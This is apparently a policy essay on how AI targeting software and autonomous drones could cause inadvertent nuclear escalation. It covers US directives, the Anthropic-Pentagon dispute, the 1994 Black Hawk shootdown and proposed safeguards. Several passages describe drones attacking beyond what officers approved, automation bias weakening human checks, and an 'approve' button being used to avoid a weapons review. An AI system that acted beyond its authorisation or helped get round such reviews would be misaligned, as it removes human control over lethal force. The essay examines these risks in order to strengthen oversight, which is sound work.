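Suppose a staff wants to open a gap in an enemy's coastal air defences for one night. The enemy has mobile radars along the coast, and some of them also help warn its leaders of attacks on its nuclear missile bases. Planning software proposes sending a drone against one radar. An officer approves the strike, a unit launches the drone, and the drone's own software finds and attacks the radar.

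| Stage | Question it answers | Whom people rely on to consider escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Which radar is worth most, and which drone can reach it? | The staff who review the plan |
| Approving officer | Is the target valid, lawful and within the commander's guidance? | The analysts who wrote the target file |
| Launching unit | Is the drone ready, and is the route safe? | The officer who approved the strike |
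| Drone | Does this object match the description in the order? | Whoever issued the order |

The developers of both systems made reasonable choices. The planner's developers left escalation to the staff because US doctrine gives the decision to people. The drone's developers can't teach it to judge how Beijing or Moscow would interpret the loss of a radar, so they built it to carry out any properly authorised order. But no stage includes a check on whether the radar matters to the enemy's nuclear forces.

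Information also gets lost between the target file and the drone. An analyst may have written in the file that the radar "may also feed early warning". The order to the drone contains a location, a description of the radar's signal, a search area and a time limit. The analyst's caveat doesn't reach the drone unless somebody has designed the order to include it.

This problem is decades old for many weapons. A cruise missile aimed at a transmitter's coordinates will also carry out a mistaken order, but the staff know before launch what it is meant to hit. If they check that target properly, the missile's automatic guidance adds little escalation risk. An autonomous weapon adds more risk when it can hit something other than the target the staff checked.

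### How an attack can go beyond what the officer approved

An autonomous weapon may choose a different target from the one that was checked. Israel's Harpy, a drone sold since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match those in its memory. An officer who sends one approves a type of radar within an area rather than a particular radar. The signal may reveal the radar's model, but not which headquarters receives its data. If the officer checked only the radar named in the plan, the drone may destroy a neighbouring one that nobody has checked. The staff would therefore have to check every radar of that type that might be in the area, including any that arrive after take-off.

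The planning software may also change the plan while the drone is in the air. Suppose another weapon has already destroyed the radar, and the software redirects the drone to a command post. If the rules treat this as a new target, someone has to approve it within minutes. If they treat it as an adjustment to an approved raid, the officer may see only a notice that the plan has changed, and the original approval then covers a target the officer never considered.

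Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that today's drones are vulnerable because jamming, terrain or distance can cut them off from their operators. Developers want autonomy largely so that a drone can keep operating when this happens. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, though Russia's V2U has come closest. But elsewhere in the paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so it is unclear how much the V2U can do.

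Nobody can recall a drone that carries on after losing contact, even if the president has just decided to spare the area. When an intelligence officer made his last call about the Belgrade target, by contrast, commanders could still have recalled the crew.

The 2012 edition of the US policy on autonomous weapons partly addressed this danger by requiring that some weapons on uncrewed vehicles be unable to choose new targets after losing contact. That rule would stop a drone from switching to another radar, but it would not stop the drone from attacking the approved radar if that target had been approved by mistake.

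Several weapons can also do more damage together than anyone approved. Suppose the enemy has four radars covering the approach to its missile bases. The staff judge that the enemy could tolerate losing two but might see the loss of three or four as preparation for a disarming attack. They approve strikes on two radars and send two drones against each, in case one fails. Each drone has a 70 per cent chance of destroying whatever it attacks.

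If the drones can attack only their assigned radars, the raid can destroy two at most, and 1.8 on average. If the second drone instead looks for another working radar when the first succeeds, the average rises to 2.8, which is why a commander might want this feature. But the raid then has a 65 per cent chance of destroying more than two radars, and a 24 per cent chance of destroying all four. This can happen even though every drone follows its instructions and the officer's approval was sound for the raid as the officer understood it.

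### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

The best-known case of a check lost between military units involved no AI. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there, and an Air Force radar plane with a crew of 19 was controlling the airspace.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, reconstructed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed it again in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Their accounts show several separate safeguards failing on the same morning:

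- Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered it, but the helicopters routinely flew in earlier, and the Army believed that the rule did not apply to them.
- The helicopters were transmitting the identification code for Turkey, because nobody had made sure that Army crews knew the zone had its own code.
- The fighters and the helicopters were on different radio frequencies, so neither could hear the other.
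- On the radar plane, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The first had spoken to the helicopters but never passed them to the second.

When the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact, the controller for the zone answered that he saw nothing there. After a second report, the controller confirmed a contact but did not warn that it might be friendly. The pilots flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and fired less than eight minutes after the first report. The second pilot had not positively identified the helicopters, but the lead pilot took his reply as confirmation.

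The pilots relied on the radar plane to tell them about friendly aircraft, while its controllers left identification to the pilots. Snook attributes this to "practical drift". Over nearly three years, each group had adapted the written rules to suit its own work, while expecting the other groups to follow them. Leveson stresses that accidents often happen where two controllers' areas meet or overlap, because each may think the other is in charge. A court martial tried one officer, the captain who supervised the controllers, and acquitted him.

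The hand-off from planner to drone has the same weakness. The officer relies on the analysts, the launching unit relies on the officer, and the drone's designers rely on the order. Everyone in Iraq also had reason to believe that the arrangements worked, because nearly three years had passed without such an accident. An escalation check would get even less testing, since wars between nuclear-armed states are so rare.

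The case is weaker evidence about autonomy itself. The fighter pilots looked at the helicopters and still misidentified them, so having a pilot does not guarantee against a mistaken strike. Software would also not drift in Snook's sense, because it does not invent shortcuts as crews do, although the people who configure it might. But any of several people could have prevented the shootdown by asking one more question over the radio, and an automated hand-off has fewer people who could ask.

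### What the US directive covers

The main US policy is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by FAS in 2012).

The directive sets out when a weapon is autonomous enough to need an extra review before development, as Lawfare explains. Reviewers must make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is often mistaken for a ban, but Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

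Parts of the directive would help in the hypothetical raid. The directive requires weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further instructions. This limits how far a drone can fly in search of a second radar.

But the reviewers are looking for "unintended engagements", which the directive aims to reduce. These are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A drone that strikes the wrong building has made such an attack, but one that destroys the radar in its order has not, even if the enemy's leaders take the loss as the start of a nuclear war. The directive therefore addresses accidental escalation much better than inadvertent escalation.

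The directive also leaves out most planning software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this gap to a presumption that human judgement remains intact when software only shapes the decision to use force. In their view, the software narrows the options before anyone sees them. They want the directive to cover these systems and to require a named person to answer for each attack that uses them.

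Bondar and Mande read the same policy differently. They argue that its definition depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, so software that selects a target and orders a drone to strike it would be "selecting and engaging" in the directive's own terms. Officials still apply the definition only to the drone. Bondar and Mande want the revised version to include such software explicitly. They also want the US military to adopt autonomy faster to keep up with Russia and Ukraine, so restraint is not their main aim.

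The two readings are compatible because Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe software that leaves the final decision to a person, while Bondar and Mande anticipate software that doesn't. Under the CSIS definition, a planner that sends drones to attack by itself would need a weapons review, but adding an "approve" button would remove that requirement because an operator would then have intervened. A developer could therefore avoid the review by adding the button, even though an officer who presses it for 300 targets in an hour may add little scrutiny.

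In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also sees the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon as a critical gap, and favours updating the current definitions over replacing them.

Other US rules apply to planning software at different stages, including an instruction on AI-assisted coding that took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers must check the code for logical errors. These checks could catch some of the poor coding that Klare and Liang worry about, but they would miss an objective that leaves out escalation if the planner's code works perfectly.

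The department also set out six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. They encourage practices such as real-time monitoring but are not binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions.

Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to apply the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300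 projects, but the answers on monitoring matter for the hand-off between planner and weapon because, if nobody monitors how the two behave together, nobody will learn that each system depends on a check that the other doesn't perform.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December there was no reliable public report that the department had issued the update, so the 2023 edition remains the latest known version.

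The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new edition to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording allows the department to cover decision-support software used in planning but does not require it to.

The rules could also reach planners through a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which might well include software like Maven, or through a classified annex. The memorandum ordered both by the same day as the directive. Because the annex is classified, outsiders won't know whether it deals with nuclear risk in conventional planning.

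Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. But its accountability paragraph makes commanders answerable "at every level of command" only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, not escalation. A separate paragraph requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's results and correct them. A drone that has lost its radio link would probably not meet that definition.

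The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance". That guidance probably includes a framework from October 2024 that repeated the US promise to keep a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither renews nor withdraws that promise.

### The dispute with Anthropic

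Software companies could also provide a check by refusing certain uses of their products. The memorandum directs the department to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that US forces depend on. A dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Claude has been part of Maven, had already brought the same question to court.

The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for the weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence contracts.

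A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the decision reasonable because the company's restrictions might interfere with military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

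The legal position is unsettled. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials have since backed the company's request for the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. They argue that the Washington ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

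Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

Neither side's position would protect the escalation check in the invented raid. Anthropic's limit concerns weapons that fire without a human decision, so an officer could still use Claude to help draft a list of radars and then approve it. The department wants to be sure that a system will work when a commander needs it, and the judges in the majority worried about a weapon that fails to fire. Escalation checks are meant to stop strikes that would work as intended but should not go ahead. The dispute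 still matters for the hand-off because companies will find it riskier to act as an outside check on how the military uses their software if the ruling stands.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

The department is also changing who is in charge of the weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. An internal memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing the first permanent commander and a start date of 1 October 2027 for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

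It may not happen on that schedule or in that form. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. Vincent writes that a new command like this needs authorisation by law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* finds that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although some of its planned buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority over operational testing.

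The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, but not who would check their targets. In a war with China, Indo-Pacific Command would presumably choose the targets, Strategic Command would know most about the nuclear risks, and the new command would know best how the drones behave when their targets have moved.

The Black Hawk case suggests how this arrangement could go wrong. Army helicopters and Air Force fighters worked under one task force, but each service knew things about its own aircraft that the other didn't. In the invented raid, planners might know that the enemy could tolerate the loss of two radars but not that the drones will look for others, while the drone specialists might know about the search feature but not why the limit was two. A single command for autonomous weapons could also reduce the danger if someone gave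 it the job of setting one standard for how drones choose new targets and explaining it to every planning staff.

### International pledges and talks

Agreements between states leave a similar gap. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The first commitment does not cover a conventional attack like the radar raid, and the second, though broad enough to cover one, does not require either military to do anything specific.

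In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November.

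If a US drone mistakenly destroyed a radar that nobody had chosen, an incident channel could let US officials explain within minutes instead of days. But Chinese leaders might not believe them, as happened after the 1999 embassy bombing, and a claim that the drone had picked the target itself might sound especially convenient. The channel also can't replace a check in the strike plan, because it works only after something has gone wrong.

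United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Klare and Liang observe that these talks concentrate on weapons that could violate the laws of war, for instance by failing to tell soldiers from civilians, and have paid less attention to nuclear risk. A military radar on an empty stretch of coast is a lawful target, and a drone that hits it without harming a civilian complies with the laws of war. A treaty that prevented every violation of those laws could therefore still permit the raid.

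A treaty might still help indirectly. Klare and Liang favour rules that require human supervision at all times. Whatever their purpose, such rules would reduce the danger from drones that change targets or lose contact, but they would not help with an omission in the plan that the human supervisor also missed.

The United States and its allies have promoted a wider set of voluntary guidelines, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department presented these as applying to decision-support systems as well as weapons, so on paper they cover both the planner and the weapon.

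### The Pentagon's answer

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision under its new network of AI agents. The April 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

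This is plausible as a description of today's planning software. In the public demonstrations of Maven, a person selects the target and orders the strike, and no evidence has emerged that the software has launched an attack by itself. If that remains true, the most extreme version of Klare and Liang's scenario, in which planning software sends weapons to attack with no person in between, does not describe US forces.

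The statement fits weapons less well, because the Patriot can fire automatically and the department has a directive on weapons that select their own targets. The official may have meant only AI planning tools, or may not have counted older automatic systems as AI.

The larger difficulty is that the hand-off can fail even with a commander in charge at every step. In the simplest version of the raid, an officer approves the strike on the radar, the drone hits that radar, and no machine selects anything without permission. The officer could have stopped the strike but saw no reason to, because they did not know the radar had a nuclear role.

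Holding someone responsible still helps somewhat, as Skitka and colleagues' experiment on accountability suggests. A commander who expects to answer for an attack's effects, including the enemy's reaction, has a reason to ask more questions beforehand. But in 1994 the commander of the task force in Iraq was responsible for both the fighters and the helicopters, and that did not ensure that anyone told the fighter pilots where the helicopters were.

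The raid on the four radars is the hardest test of the Pentagon's answer. Suppose two units each launch two of the drones. Each unit's commander is in charge of an attack on one radar, and the joint commander above them is in charge of the whole raid. To enforce the limit of two, the joint commander would have to learn before launch that the drones search for new targets, then either switch that feature off or assign someone to count the radars as they are destroyed. The public rules require the weapon to stay within the commander's intentions, but when those intentions include a limit on how much of the enemy's warning system to destroy, the rules don't require anyone to program that limit into the weapon or tell the people who launch it.

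## Could the same software make escalation checks stronger?

A computer can easily count radars as drones destroy them, which is tedious work for a staff during a night raid. Software that already tracks every weapon could warn the joint commander when the second radar stops transmitting, and hold back any drone that has not yet launched. When developers add a good check, every staff that uses the program gets it, as they would a bad formula.

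### Applying the same rule to every target

A tired officer may check the nine-hundredth target on a list less carefully than the first, but software applies a rule the same way each time. It can also compare records that nobody would think to open together. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a single shared system for air planning to remove the conflicts between separate spreadsheets by continuously cross-checking the data. Before the Belgrade bombing, a program that read both the databases and the 1997 intelligence report could have flagged their different addresses for the Chinese embassy.

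A cross-check can catch an error only if the software can read the records and the records disagree. The analyst who noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed recorded the change in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. Intelligence on nuclear forces may be even harder to connect, because agencies restrict access to their most sensitive sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that secrecy rules already force planners to keep separate copies of target lists. Even with full access, a cross-check would miss the error if every record wrongly described a bunker as an ordinary command post.

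They also warn that officers who believe the system "already cross-checks everything" may do less checking themselves. In Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiment, students caught unflagged problems 97 per cent of the time without a computer and 59 per cent of the time with one. Suppose staff performed the same way, and the software flagged 80 per cent of the nuclear-related targets on a list. Even if staff acted on every flag, they would find only about 92 per cent of those targets in total, fewer than they would find without the software. The software would have to flag more than about 93 per cent to improve the result.

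Real staff probably find far fewer than 97 per cent of nuclear roles, since no gauge displays them. If they found 60 per cent unaided, and their attention fell by the same proportion, the same software would raise the share found to about 87 per cent. Automated checks therefore help most when a staff's existing checks are poor. This may be true of US planners, whose public doctrine doesn't require anyone to assess the risk.

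### Forecasting an enemy's reaction

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes a more ambitious use of AI. A model would help planners in a war with China judge how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response. It would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, assumptions about China's aims, the forces on each side and how much each side believes it has at stake. Peters opposes giving AI authority over target sets or nuclear launches.

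To illustrate, he imagines asking the model how China would respond to a conventional attack that destroys a naval base on the island of Hainan. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large-scale conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. The numbers are invented, but the idea is appealing because a commander who saw such estimates would have to decide whether destroying one naval base was worth a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack.

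Peters argues that if AI models can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But it is hard to find out whether they can. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts because they make thousands of them. Rejecting a 12 per cent forecast of nuclear use at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take 24 strikes like the one on Hainan, all without nuclear use, and rejecting a 2 per cent forecast would take 149.

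The shortage of cases also affects training. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a CNA study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) point out that crises and wars are rare and usually unlike one another, so most training data will come from peacetime competition. A model might learn from such data that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. But in a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy that switched from missiles to cyberattacks might be trying to de-escalate.

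More data would not settle every question. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question that nobody can answer with complete certainty. Profiles of individual leaders also have limited value where no leader decides alone. According to SIPRI, the leaders of France, Russia and the United States can each order nuclear use alone, while China may require a collective body's approval.

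Human experts have no more cases to learn from than a model does, so none of this shows that they would predict better. A model may be more useful for comparing options than for estimating the risk of each one. If it rates hunting submarines at sea as safer than bombing the transmitter that serves them, the ranking could be right even if both risk estimates are ten times too low. But the ranking depends on facts the model may lack, such as how many other ways China has to communicate with its missile submarines.

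A forecast meant to prevent a strike can also encourage it. Planners who fear that any attack on the Hainan base would bring a nuclear response will probably leave it alone, but they might recommend the attack if a model put the chance of that response at 1 per cent. McDonnell and colleagues list planning and decision support among the uses of AI that have an uncertain effect on nuclear risk. They note that analysis revealing what enemy leaders value could also help a state find new ways to threaten those things.

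### Warnings that don't depend on a forecast

Software can help without estimating the risk of escalation as a number. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, identifies two especially promising uses of AI: tracking signs of approaching conflict and listing possible outcomes immediately after a shock. A similar list for a proposed strike might alert planners to a reaction they had overlooked. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution expressed the same hope to Tech Brew (2024), saying that software which offers options without replacing human judgement "becomes like a check". The policy brief that the article discusses still urges "utmost caution" towards using language models in military decisions.

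McDonnell and colleagues suggest a tool that compares the two sides' doctrines and standard procedures and flags routine actions, such as missile tests or reconnaissance flights, that could cross a rival's red lines during a crisis. Because doctrine is written down, the tool wouldn't need data from past nuclear wars. It could flag an air raid that might meet the condition in Russia's 2024 doctrine about a massive launch of aircraft and missiles across its border, but it couldn't determine how many missiles Moscow would count as massive or how much of the doctrine is bluff.

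They also suggest training software to favour de-escalation, which they call putting "a proverbial thumb on the scale". In their account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended actions that would have led to nuclear war, and only a couple argued effectively against them. A future president may have no such dissenting advisers. The idea is technically plausible, since short instructions have made language models less escalatory in simulations. But software that always favours restraint doesn't show officers which strikes are dangerous, and they may learn to discount its advice.

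These suggestions come from existing literature and two expert workshops, not from tests of working tools. The study also deals mainly with nuclear operations rather than conventional planning. McDonnell and colleagues add that badly implemented efforts to capture the benefits could raise nuclear risk.

### Changes to the data and the plan

Klare and Liang make four recommendations in their Arms Control Association brief, but none would change how planning software scores a strike. Two concern nuclear command. Klare and Liang want nuclear powers to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. They also want the United States to keep the existing layers of human oversight when it replaces its older command systems. With such safeguards, someone in the country under attack might have time to doubt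 that a disarming attack had begun.

The planning software's failures suggest other remedies, such as a mandatory entry for nuclear role in every target record. The options would be "nuclear", "possibly nuclear", "none found" and "not studied", and the entry would include the date of the last assessment. The software would reject any target with a blank entry and send unstudied ones to an analyst. This would prevent it from treating an unstudied site as harmless, and would allow the DF-26 to be accurately labeled "possibly nuclear". It would not correct a wrong entry, and analysts with thousands of records to complete might choose "none found" to clear the queue. The entry would also make no difference if the program's formula gave it too little weight.

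A hard stop on listed sites would solve the weighting problem, because the software could not include such a site in any plan, however valuable the target, until a specified headquarters released it. US commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the war with Iran, which is a reason to have someone outside the command seeking the strike decide on release. But the stop protects only the sites on the list, so it relies on the same intelligence as the entry for a site's nuclear role.

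Even a complete list would not flag three strikes that are each acceptable but together look like a disarming attack. Catching those would require reviewing the whole set of strikes, including everything the enemy has lost since the war began. Software is well suited to tracking the losses, but people would have to set the limits, such as two radars out of four. The reviewers would also need to know about allied strikes and cyberattacks, which secrecy rules might keep out of the shared record.

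### Reviewers, tests and accountability

SIPRI suggests that training standards for military AI could build in redundancy by having users cross-check information from several sources and systems. In strike planning, this could mean appointing an escalation reviewer who doesn't rely on the targeting database. Even a less thorough reviewer could then notice that some targets have nuclear roles missing from the database, unless both relied on the same satellite pictures.

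The reviewer's job would also need protection from cuts like those that shrank Central Command's civilian-harm team. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs.

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend testing planning software on simulated "military ranges" and measuring how well it follows its operators' intent under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation. Testers could plant nuclear-related targets in these simulations and count how many are missed, whether because of the formula, the data or the reviewers. Units could repeat the test as part of the regular certification that CSET proposes. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* also recommends involving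 senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on, which would let them see the failures.

Software that flagged all 50 planted targets could still miss up to 6 per cent of similar ones, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test would also cover only the kinds of target that testers had thought of. If developers fixed a failure, they would need to run the whole test again because, as CSET notes, making AI more robust tends to reduce its performance and may worsen another problem.

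Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to answer for each AI-assisted attack. If that person's duties explicitly include checking for escalation risk, this could prevent the approving officer and the launching unit from each leaving the check to someone else. But an accountable officer who sees only the faulty record will still approve the strike.

The memo would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Four of the six phases in US doctrine deal with a target before the attack, so 1,000 targets would need 4,000 reviews. At two minutes per review, that is about 133 hours of work, or less than seven hours each for 20 people. A large staff could manage this, but two minutes is too short to ask another agency what else a transmitter does.

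Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for legal reviews of the software, but these reviews would probably miss escalation risks because a lawful strike can still provoke a nuclear response. Their proposal for logs and readable records of the software's reasoning may help more. CSET recommends that units appoint a Responsible AI Officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the armed forces already document accidents. If those officers also recorded every nuclear-related target that a reviewer removed from a software-generated plan, developers could study real cases that the software missed, although the records wouldn't show how the enemy would have reacted.

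CSET also wants commanders to specify when, where and in what circumstances staff may use the software. A commander could, for example, let staff use it to rank targets in Iran, but only to organise data about targets in mainland China. That would remove the danger of a bad ranking where the consequences would be worst, though staff would still depend on the same database. CSET's proposal to train operators and test them before they qualify is less promising for this problem, because training did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka and colleagues' follow-up study.

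### Limits on weapons that change targets

Klare and Liang want binding rules on human supervision that would also require an autonomous weapon to deactivate automatically if it lost radio contact with its controllers. In the raid on the four radars, this would prevent a drone from hunting for another target without supervision, but it wouldn't protect an approved radar whose nuclear role the staff had missed.

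The enemy could also exploit the rule easily, since jamming the radio link would disable the drone. If each drone had an even chance of losing contact, the average number of radars destroyed would fall from 1.8 to about 1.2. A narrower rule could let a drone that has lost contact attack only its assigned target. The raid would still destroy 1.8 radars on average and never more than two, but nobody could recall a drone that had lost contact if the president changed the order.

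### Hotlines and notification

SIPRI suggests that military hotlines and agreements to notify a rival could reduce the nuclear risk from decision-support systems. A message explaining that a strike on a radar had no nuclear purpose might stop the rival's leaders from misreading the strike, if they believed the message, but it would not restore the warning the radar had provided.

US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, so such a line may not stay open during a war. The two countries agreed to restore the suspended hotline in November 2023 but have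 made limited use of it since.

Strikes on command networks could also physically cut a hotline. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, is also working on CATALINK, a resilient global communications system meant to prevent conflict or escalation.

The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents is less clearly defined. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking how the agreement would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify what would happen after an alert. If planning software worked as its developers intended and recommended striking a radar,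 and an officer approved the strike, perhaps neither government would regard the result as an AI incident.

Klare and Liang also want nuclear powers to discuss the dangers of autonomous weapons and decision-support software, ideally in talks between Russia, China and the United States. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *APEC Summit* (2026) that the leaders of the three countries met together for the first time on 19 November 2026 and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Its summary of their declaration does not mention military AI.

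### What the checks would cost

Every additional check takes time, and delay matters most with targets that move. A DF-26 launcher could leave its position, or fire at an air base, while a headquarters considered whether to release it as a target. Commanders could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance who may release a launcher and under what conditions. But if they made release too easy, the hard stop would become another warning that staff click through.

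A list of nuclear-related sites would also be valuable to the enemy, who could learn from a stolen copy which bunkers US intelligence had identified and which it had missed. Even without a copy, the enemy could see which sites survived heavy bombing and guess that the list protected them.

The enemy could then shelter ordinary forces beside those sites. In the invented example, moving the depot's stores into the missile garrison would raise the garrison's military value from 8 to 12, and a hard stop would protect all of it. As Talmadge notes, China may already have mixed its forces to gain this kind of protection. Restricting such a site would therefore be better than ruling it out permanently, because the president could still approve a strike if the enemy exploited the protection. But the garrison would be just as dangerous to attack as before, so the president would have to accept the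 nuclear risk or leave the sheltered forces alone.
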